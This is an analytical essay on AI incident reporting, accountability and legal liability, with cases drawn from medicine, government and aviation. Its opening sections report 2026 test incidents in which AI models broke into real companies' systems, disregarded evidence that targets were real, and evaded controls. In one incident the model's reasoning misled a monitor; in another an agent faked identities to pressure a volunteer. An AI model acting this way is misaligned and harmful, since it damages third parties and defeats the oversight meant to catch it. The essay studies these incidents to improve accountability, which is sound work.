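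Anthropic found three incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July, stopped its cyber tests that day and had found the three incidents by the next day. It told the three affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

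The search missed some records. In August, while assembling files for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also had to correct its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it judged that the models had misread or disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly. It said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. A company that reports within days may honestly get the cause wrong, so a reporting law should require a follow-up report.

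The same problem can affect automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions in the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In another incident, the monitor needed the reasoning to detect the harm, so an organisation should probably run the monitor both with and without it.

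Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new monitor that blocks escape attempts during a test and alerts a person. Before each test, outside testers must now check that the environment is sealed and the task is solvable, and state its limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, when the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false.

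Britain's AISI had deliberately given agents internet access during tests so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had acted outside their task in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of being alerted. It found no resulting harm, but admitted that it had not revisited its decision on internet access quickly enough as models improved. Staff must now justify internet access each time, and AISI is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test.

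On 5 August, Meta disclosed a breach by its AI model (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). Meta attributed the model's internet access to a mistake by an evaluation partner (Moon, 2026, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*). Google's models had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test that Irregular ran. Google confirmed this only in September, after a newspaper had reported it (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

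A shorter legal deadline would have changed little in the OpenAI and AISI cases or in Anthropic's first three incidents. Each organisation published within about a week of discovery, well inside California's 15-day limit. Most of Anthropic's delay came before anyone knew there was something to report, when a 72-hour deadline would not yet have started.

The American definitions also probably do not cover these cases, since nobody is known to have been hurt. OpenAI's agents evaded its controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they deceived the company in the legal sense. The EU's code of practice fits better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. It is less clear how far the code applies to a research model that a company never meant to release.

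### The comparison with aviation

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the approach to Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The US aviation regulator then created a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976.

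Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report a mistake or near miss to NASA, which removes their names and warns others of the danger. NASA has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator will generally not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. People therefore have a reason to report errors that nobody else saw.

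AI companies have no comparable channel, and the 2026 incidents resemble the one at United. Anthropic's first known breach, in January, and Google's, in May, both happened in tests that Irregular supplied. If someone had noticed the January breach and warned every developer that used such tests, those developers could have checked their connections months earlier. California protects employees of frontier developers who raise concerns about catastrophic dangers, but that law does little for an engineer who wants to admit leaving a connection open, or a doctor who signed a letter without reading it properly.

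The US National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of both the airlines and the regulator, investigates aviation accidents. It can demand records and testimony. The manufacturer supplies expertise, but the board leads the investigation and determines the probable cause. Its purpose is to prevent future accidents, and American law bars the use of its conclusions about the cause in lawsuits for damages. Airliners must carry flight recorders, so investigators rarely depend on an airline's own account.

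After the AI incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each investigated themselves and invited METR to examine what had happened. Anthropic's agreement gives METR wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. This access is generous, but like METR's other work at Anthropic, it depends on the company's invitation. No public body has a general duty to investigate serious AI incidents, preserve the records and tell every other developer what to fix.

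Aviation has some advantages that AI cannot copy. Aircraft of one type are much alike and change slowly, and crashes are obvious. AI products change every few weeks, and their errors, such as leaving an allergy out of a patient's record, can go unnoticed. A national investigation board would therefore see mainly the most conspicuous failures. A confidential reporting channel would be cheaper to set up and could start with hospitals and testing companies, whose staff see many of the small errors that no law requires anyone to report.

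## How responsibility gets lost between developer, deployer and user

A confidential reporting channel helps an industry learn from its errors, partly by protecting the people who admit them. But a patient harmed by an error may want somebody to explain what happened and to face consequences if the explanation is poor. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor, such as a hospital or an official, has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an inspector or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

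Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, sets a fairly modest standard for consequences. They can be as informal as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. But he does not consider openness alone enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine what an organisation publishes. A developer that issues a system card gives readers information, but they cannot make it answer questions. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer, since METR can ask questions and publish a judgement, but the consequences depend on other people.

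### Four barriers from 1996

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that computers were making it easier for nobody to answer for harm, and she described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated these barriers for machine learning and connected them to Bovens's test.

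One barrier to accountability is the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to a product, the person whose action triggers a harm often did not make the decision behind it. Trained models make this worse because a firm that builds on another company's model inherits the choices of everyone who worked on that model. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a fault through these layers as a difficult technical problem that engineers can solve.

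Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the whole organisation to account, hold its head to account for everyone below, hold any member to account for the whole group, or judge each person by what they did. Judging individuals is the fairest, and doctors' disciplinary tribunals work this way, but it requires knowing in detail who did what. Holding the organisation to account avoids that problem, but a forum still has to choose among the hospital, Epic and OpenAI.

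A second barrier is the idea that "bugs" are inevitable. Nissenbaum complained that people accept them as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Machine learning makes the excuse more plausible, because every trained model gets some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with a tested accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its makers can describe each missed tumour as an expected error, and if it does worse, they can blame a bug. Either way, they don't have to explain why they thought 94% was good enough.

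People also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The word "autonomous" encourages this. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) points out that "autonomous behaviour" sounds like a full explanation when an AI agent deletes a company's live system, even though people chose the agent's permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

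The last barrier is that software companies claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming legal responsibility for them in the terms of service. Trade secrets then obstruct the first stage of Bovens's test, the explanation. A hospital cannot fully explain a bad letter to a patient if the prompt used to generate it is Epic's confidential property.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

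Nissenbaum's barriers make a responsible person hard to find. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that with learning machines there may be no such person. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator is responsible while the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.
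3. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its training and surroundings, so its programmer cannot fully predict or check it.
4. The operator often cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast, has information the operator lacks, or would cost too much to watch.
5. So nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.
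6. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, so it has to find a way to deal with the gap.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but accepted more false alarms, which can cause healthy patients great distress and expense. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm. He also rejects having an expert check every result as a remedy, because a clinic with such an expert would not need the program.

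The argument applies less well to Groningen's discharge tool. GPT-4o does not retrain itself on each letter it writes, and a doctor is available to read every draft. The third step partly holds, because nobody can inspect the model and tell which letters it will get wrong. But a company can still estimate how many letters will contain an error by testing the tool. Matthias correctly objects that a statistic cannot guarantee against a particular error, but the decision to sell or buy the tool depends on the error rate, and the people who make that decision control how much testing they do first. Matthias also allows that the maker of a self-learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

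### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology does not create a gap in responsibility. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices that people can adapt to new machines. For example, if nobody deserves blame for a bad letter, the hospital can still owe the patient an explanation and a promise to change its checks.

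Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges pessimists about responsibility gaps to say exactly when a gap occurs and why it would be bad. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are welcome because handing a machine a tragic choice, one where no option meets every moral demand, can spare a person the burden.

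Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, warn that if people can regularly escape blame, they have less incentive to prevent harm, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat. They also discuss a defence of some responsibility gaps by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI. The ETSI security standard and most developers' safety frameworks support this reply, since they largely let the organisation applying them decide what level of risk is acceptable.

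Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps, and the examples below apply them to AI in hospitals and government.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented the error |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the action to the people it affects | A doctor cannot tell a patient why the tool left something out |
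| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to citizens | A benefits office cannot justify a figure that a contractor's software produced |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job and are able to do it | Engineers assume that the hospital will catch every error |

The gaps have different causes, so a remedy for one may do little for the others. A law can make a company compensate the patient without producing an explanation, and software that produces explanations doesn't give anyone a motive to consider them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want organisations to design software, jobs and institutions together for "meaningful human control", rather than remedy each gap separately. The whole system should respond to the relevant human reasons, and the people in it should be able to do their part. This is a sensible aim, but they leave most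 of the practical detail to later work.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the person closest to it, even if they had limited control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas blaming this person protects the reputation of the technology.

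Elish's first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, and the indirect one was misleading, so the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but designers had decided what the displays would show, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the blocked pipe where the accident began.

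In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the responsibility. They also criticised Uber for its inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks and for failing to guard against the inattention that develops when people watch a machine that nearly always works.

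Medsker and Virmani add that the people in the crumple zone also do much of the work that prevents failures, while the AI gets the credit. A hospital might report very few errors in its letters because its doctors correct the AI's drafts every day. If a doctor misses an error, the doctor looks careless because that record makes the tool look reliable.

### Who answers for the missing allergy

Suppose the patient whose discharge letter left out a penicillin allergy had a severe reaction instead of a rash. Who could have prevented this depends partly on why the allergy was missing from the letter. If it was in a note that the tool sent to GPT-4o, the model left it out. If it was only in a part of the record the tool does not send, the fault lies in Epic's design. If nobody had recorded it, a doctor's letter might have left it out too. Without a log of what the tool sent, the hospital may be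 unable to tell which of these happened.

| Party | What it could have done | What it might have known | Who can make it answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Train the model to leave out less | That its models sometimes omit facts, but nothing about this patient | Epic, through their contract |
| Epic | Add a program that compares the letter with the recorded allergies | Which notes the tool sends, and complaints from other hospitals | The hospital, through its contract |
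| The hospital | Test the tool on such cases, and give doctors time to check drafts | Its own test results and its doctors' workload | The patient, through a complaint, and the health inspectorate |
| The hospital doctor | Check the record before signing | The allergy, if he or she had read that part of the record | The hospital and a disciplinary tribunal |
| The family doctor | Ask the patient about allergies | That hospital letters can be incomplete | The patient and a disciplinary tribunal |

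Every party could have reduced the risk, and several knew something relevant, so this is not Matthias's gap. But a patient can reach some of them much more easily than others. A disciplinary tribunal can question the doctor about one signature, but no comparable body can ask an Epic engineer why the tool had no allergy check. The hospital could ask, but it might accept a vague answer from a supplier it depends on. Without going to court, the patient has no obvious way to question either company.

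The doctor is therefore the easiest person to hold to account, although Epic could have prevented the same error in thousands of letters. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for medical situations like this, where law exists but organisations have not clearly assigned the duties or do not carry them out. The paper separates legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. A tribunal can judge whether the doctor met professional standards, but its verdict would not show whether the hospital should have bought the tool.

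### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that accountability can fail without any machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used it to demand about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people who had received welfare benefits. A computer compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

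Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in half a year of work, then earns nothing and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the false debt is:

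13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$200) = A$5,200

The system automated the matching, the averaging and much of the correspondence. Officials had sometimes averaged incomes before, but staff had usually investigated a discrepancy before raising a debt. People decided to remove most of that checking, treat an average as proof, make recipients disprove their debts and count on the savings in the budget. They went ahead even though government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging this way would not be lawful without new legislation. Matthias's argument does not apply because the software did what its designers intended and its errors were predictable.

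Bovens's test shows that accountability broke down even though tribunals and the ombudsman could judge the scheme, as for years their judgements had little effect on it. Tribunals ruled against individual debts from 2017, but the government did not appeal, so the decisions stayed unpublished and the scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that officials had misled the ombudsman's investigation. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The royal commission could compel ministers and officials to testify, and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In 2024 a further inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct, but it could not penalise those who had already left.

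Automation contributed by making a bad policy easy to apply on a huge scale and by removing staff who might have objected. A caseworker might have noticed that a student's job had ended, but the program had no step to check for this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a similar shift in public administration generally, in which discretion moves from the official who meets the citizen to programmers and data analysts whom the public rarely sees.

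In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning risk model from 2013 to choose which applications officials should check, and nationality was one of its inputs. The results were ruinous because officials and the courts applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a small mistake could mean repaying a whole year's benefit. An official reviewed each application that the model flagged, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that reviewers received no information about why an application had a high score.

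### A person who approves each output

Organisations often respond to such failures by requiring a person to approve each output, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. This gives those who hold the organisation to account someone to question, but it protects the patient only if the reviewer notices errors, which people do not do reliably.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had made wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%, so experience made wrong suggestions less harmful to accuracy but did not remove their effect. The experiment used a small set of scans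 and far more wrong suggestions than a good product would make, so it does not show how many errors reach real patients.

Omissions may be even harder to catch. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of events, while those with a usually reliable aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to flag. A doctor who reads a fluent letter that omits an allergy is in a similar position.

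Reviewers can also become more confident as their work gets worse. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Ghanem also argues that people who see the machine's verdict before forming their own are no longer an independent check.

Even a careful reviewer may struggle with the same cases as the machine. Ghanem uses an equation from research on software reliability, which for discharge letters becomes:

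share of letters with a missed error = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the tool makes more errors on the same patients for whom doctors miss more of them. Suppose that one patient in ten has a long and complicated record:

| | Simple records (90% of patients) | Complicated records (10%) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a dangerous error | 0.5% | 5% | 0.95% |
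| Errors that the doctor would miss | 5% | 40% | 8.5% |
| Letters with a missed error | 0.025% | 2% | 0.22% |

The true rate of dangerous letters is almost three times the 0.08% obtained by multiplying the two averages. The hospital would exceed its limit of one dangerous letter in 1,000, even though both averages would satisfy the earlier safety case for the discharge tool, which allowed errors in 1% of drafts and a miss rate of 10%. To detect this, the hospital would have to measure errors and misses separately for complicated patients.

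Sending only doubtful outputs to a person saves time, but Yorke's experiment showed that a change of prompt can disable such a rule. Doctors could instead list the essential facts before they see the draft, which would make their check more independent. But the tool saves them little time if they have to reread the whole record for every letter, which is a milder version of Matthias's objection to expert checkers. A hospital that buys a tool to save time will therefore be under pressure to accept quick checks.

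Some financial regulators now put less weight on individual approvals. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important. This resembles what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, in which the head of an organisation answers for everyone below. A senior manager can hire more reviewers, change supplier or withdraw the system, whereas a reviewer can usually only correct or reject one output at a time.

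The regulators' view fits the evidence on human error, but naming a senior manager is not enough. British financial regulators can already question and punish senior managers. A hospital that names a director for AI meets Bovens's test only if an inspector or another forum can do the same to that director. The hospital also still needs the doctor's check, because no director will spot a missing allergy before the letter goes out. It should give doctors the time and information to check properly, and the hospital and its suppliers should still have to explain their own decisions after a doctor has signed.

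## How the law assigns responsibility for harm

An inspector can make a hospital director explain a bad decision, but the explanation does not pay for the patient's treatment. To get compensation, the patient must prove a legal claim against someone who can pay. There are four main routes.

| Route | What the injured person must prove | Why AI makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A contract with the defendant, a broken promise and a resulting loss | People rarely have a contract with the companies that built the system |
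| Negligence | A duty of care, careless conduct, and damage that the carelessness caused | Nobody has settled how much testing is reasonable, and companies hold the records of what went wrong |
| Strict product liability | A defect, damage and a causal link, but no carelessness | Courts may doubt that software is a product, or that one wrong output proves a defect |
| Discrimination law | Worse treatment because of a trait such as age or race, or an unjustified rule that disadvantages such a group | Each person sees only their own result and may not know that software produced it |

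### Carelessness and its consequences

The best-known case against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim heard by a tribunal in British Columbia. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 plus interest and fees.

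Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The decision does not bind other courts. The facts were also unusually simple, because Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and the airline's policy contradicted that answer.

A claim for carelessness is harder to win over a skipped assessment, because the injured person usually has to show that the assessment would probably have prevented the harm. If a hospital skipped a two-week check that had a 30% chance of finding a dangerous flaw, it could admit carelessness and still argue that the check would probably have missed the flaw. Some courts award part of the damages for a lost chance, but many require a probability above 50%, so an organisation can benefit when the available tests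 are weak.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends it to all commercially supplied software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The directive covers products that companies first put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The original text left products launched on that day under neither the old law nor the new one, and the European Union corrected the date in May 2026.

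The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product, but not information. In 2021 the European Court of Justice held that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The maker of an AI tool that writes discharge letters might argue that a bad letter is likewise only bad information. The patient could reply that the software itself is defective because it left a recorded allergy out of the letter. The patient's argument seems stronger, since the directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, but no court has yet applied the new rules.

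The patient must also show that the omission makes the tool defective, meaning less safe than the public may expect or the law requires. If the tool and doctors' own letters each endanger one patient in 1,000, Epic could argue that nobody can expect better. It could also argue that doctors are supposed to check every draft. But under the directive, a warning cannot make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration, which surely covers a tired doctor skimming a fluent letter.

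### Getting and using the evidence

A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them. It can also require a company to present technical evidence in an understandable form. In some cases the court must presume part of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

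| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or it obviously malfunctioned |
| A causal link | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, and the claimant shows that what the court is to presume is likely |

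The European Union gives machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof excessively difficult, and a claimant can qualify for a presumption without explaining how the AI works. The defendant can still rebut every presumption. The presumption for broken safety rules will also give claimants little help in AI cases at first, because the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027.

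A company that did not know about a defect can escape liability only by proving that nobody could have discovered it with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, so its own failure to look is no excuse. This rule may be the directive's most useful one for a company deciding whether to test, since cheap tests that competitors already run would be strong evidence that the defect was discoverable.

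### Updates and older products

Manufacturers could once defend themselves by proving that a defect arose after the product left their hands. They lose this defence for software they can still update. If Epic changed the prompt and the tool began to omit allergies, Epic would be liable even though the original version was safe. The same applies if a manufacturer fails to supply an update the product needs to stay safe.

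Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that an old product may also come under the new rules if it is substantially modified after the start date. Where product safety law sets no test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and raises the risk or creates a new hazard. Replacing the model behind a discharge tool might qualify, but a small change to the prompt probably would not.

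The tool at Groningen was available before December 2026, so a patient injured by it in 2027 might have to argue about whether a later update was substantial. Without a substantial update, the 1985 directive applies, which never made clear whether software was a product.

### Who is liable, and for what

An injured person can claim the full amount from the product's manufacturer or from the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer built into it. For the discharge tool, these would be Epic and possibly OpenAI. OpenAI would not be liable if it proved that the defect came from Epic's design, such as a decision not to send the allergy list to the model. A hospital that develops its own tool can also count as a manufacturer.

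Epic's liability to the patient stays the same if a doctor also missed the error, although Epic may try to recover some of the money from the hospital. This rule counters the tendency to blame whoever handled the letter last. A hacker's involvement also does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the attack exploited a weakness that made the product defective.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional use. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage disappears. Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. Some harms are not grounds for a claim by themselves, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss, such as money an AI agent spends by mistake. Someone rejected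 by a biased hiring tool must therefore claim under another law.

### Few countries were ready

A directive needs national laws to put it into effect. By late summer 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished. Twelve had published or prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress.

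Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The governing coalition confirmed that week in a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), that the bill had passed. That brings the known total to at least four countries, and others may have finished during the autumn. Austria has not finished. Januschewsky found that its government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December, five days before the deadline.

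The delay matters because people generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has transposed it. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive, but only as far as that law's wording allows. National laws may also differ, even though the directive is meant to make them uniform. Reed Smith points out that the draft laws in Finland and Sweden make it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult. Finland also denies manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

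### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between governments and the parliament. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a wider drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

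Losing the proposal mainly affects claims against deployers. A patient who sues a hospital for using a tool carelessly, or a small business that loses money because of an AI system, now depends on national rules of proof. But the proposal would not have created a new right to compensation, so a claimant whose national law did not recognise their loss would still have received nothing.

Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right replied that the AI Act is enough. But the Act mostly sets requirements for companies before and after release, and fines for breaking it do not go to the people harmed. Another gap is who should be held responsible when AI agents cause harm during testing, a question Jahangir (2026) discusses in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the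 Parliament.

The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates that gap. Hugging Face could not claim under the new product rules because it is a company. OpenAI could also argue that it never put the test model on the market. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, wants a liability act that covers testing and development. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a related idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

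### California's AB 316

Since January 2026, the Californian law AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers the whole supply chain, so it would apply to a model developer, a software firm and a hospital.

AB 316 does not make defendants automatically liable. The injured person still has to prove negligence or another legal claim, and defendants can argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another company was more at fault. A developer could no longer argue that the AI acted by itself, but it could argue that no reasonable test would have predicted the behaviour. The practical effect may be modest, both because these defences remain and because Air Canada lost with a similar excuse without any such statute.

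### Three American lawsuits

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and been turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he is suing the software company rather than the employers.

Workday argued that it only supplied tools to employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed much of the case to continue, because employers had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to Workday, which could make it their agent under discrimination law. In May 2025 the judge also provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. To prove that it did, the applicants need evidence about large numbers of people, which Workday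 and its customers hold. Workday denies discriminating and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether product liability law applies to chatbots. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot made by Character.AI, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the app could count as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also let claims continue against Google, which had links to the company. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle the case and similar ones in other states. The families could receive compensation without a trial, but no higher court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product.

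In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI over his death. They allege that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to launch before a Google announcement. OpenAI denied that it had caused the death and said Adam had violated its terms of use. If a court examines the allegation, it could force OpenAI to produce records of the tests, which outsiders otherwise know about only from leaks and the company's own reports.

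Miriam Vogel, who leads the non-profit EqualAI, says courts increasingly hold deployers liable instead of developers, according to Fox Business' *AI innovation is outpacing governance, leaving companies exposed, EqualAI warns*. She may be right about ordinary business disputes, but the article cites no cases, and the three American lawsuits all target companies higher up the supply chain than deployers.

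### The duty and the evidence can be in different places

An organisation may be legally required to explain a decision but lack the records to do so. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that business software often records an AI service's inputs and outputs. The software may not record the model version, the prompt, the documents the AI system retrieved or the thresholds it applied.

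An Austrian phone company refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score that another firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had calculated. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the person was entitled to a meaningful explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used their data, and that a firm claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator. The ruling helps more when the firm that must explain also holds the records than when the duty falls on a deployer and the records belong to its supplier.

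The product liability directive has the same limit, because its disclosure rules cover only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If a patient sues Epic but OpenAI holds the decisive records, national law determines whether the court can order OpenAI, which is not a party to the case, to hand them over. The patient might sue both companies partly to avoid this problem, but that makes the case more expensive.

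The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Someone harmed by a defective product has three years to sue, starting only once they know of the harm, the defect and the company responsible. An organisation could therefore lawfully delete the best evidence before anyone files a claim, unless another rule requires it to keep the logs longer. The reports that companies must file about serious incidents would remain, but few injuries will lead to one.

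### How contracts move the cost

A supplier's contract with a hospital cannot take away the patient's rights under the new directive, but it can decide which of the two bears the cost afterwards. Suppose a hospital pays a supplier €200,000 a year, and their contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. A patient sues the hospital for negligence and wins €2 million. Even if the supplier caused the error, the hospital can recover only €200,000 from the supplier and must bear the remaining €1.8 million.

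If the patient sues the supplier for a defective product instead, the cap does not reduce the patient's compensation. But if the hospital agreed in the contract to reimburse the supplier, it could still end up paying some of that compensation. A large hospital group might negotiate better terms, while a small clinic probably has to accept what it is offered.

The directive's new product rules leave financial losses to contracts and national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the American bank JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent. If such an agent made a bad payment that injured nobody, the product rules would not help the client.

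Contracts can also solve part of the evidence problem. Reed Smith advises companies to settle in their contracts who supplies safety updates and who must share the information needed to defend a claim. A hospital should ask for version histories, the prompt used for each letter and a retention period of years, not months, because without these terms it may have to defend a tool it cannot examine.

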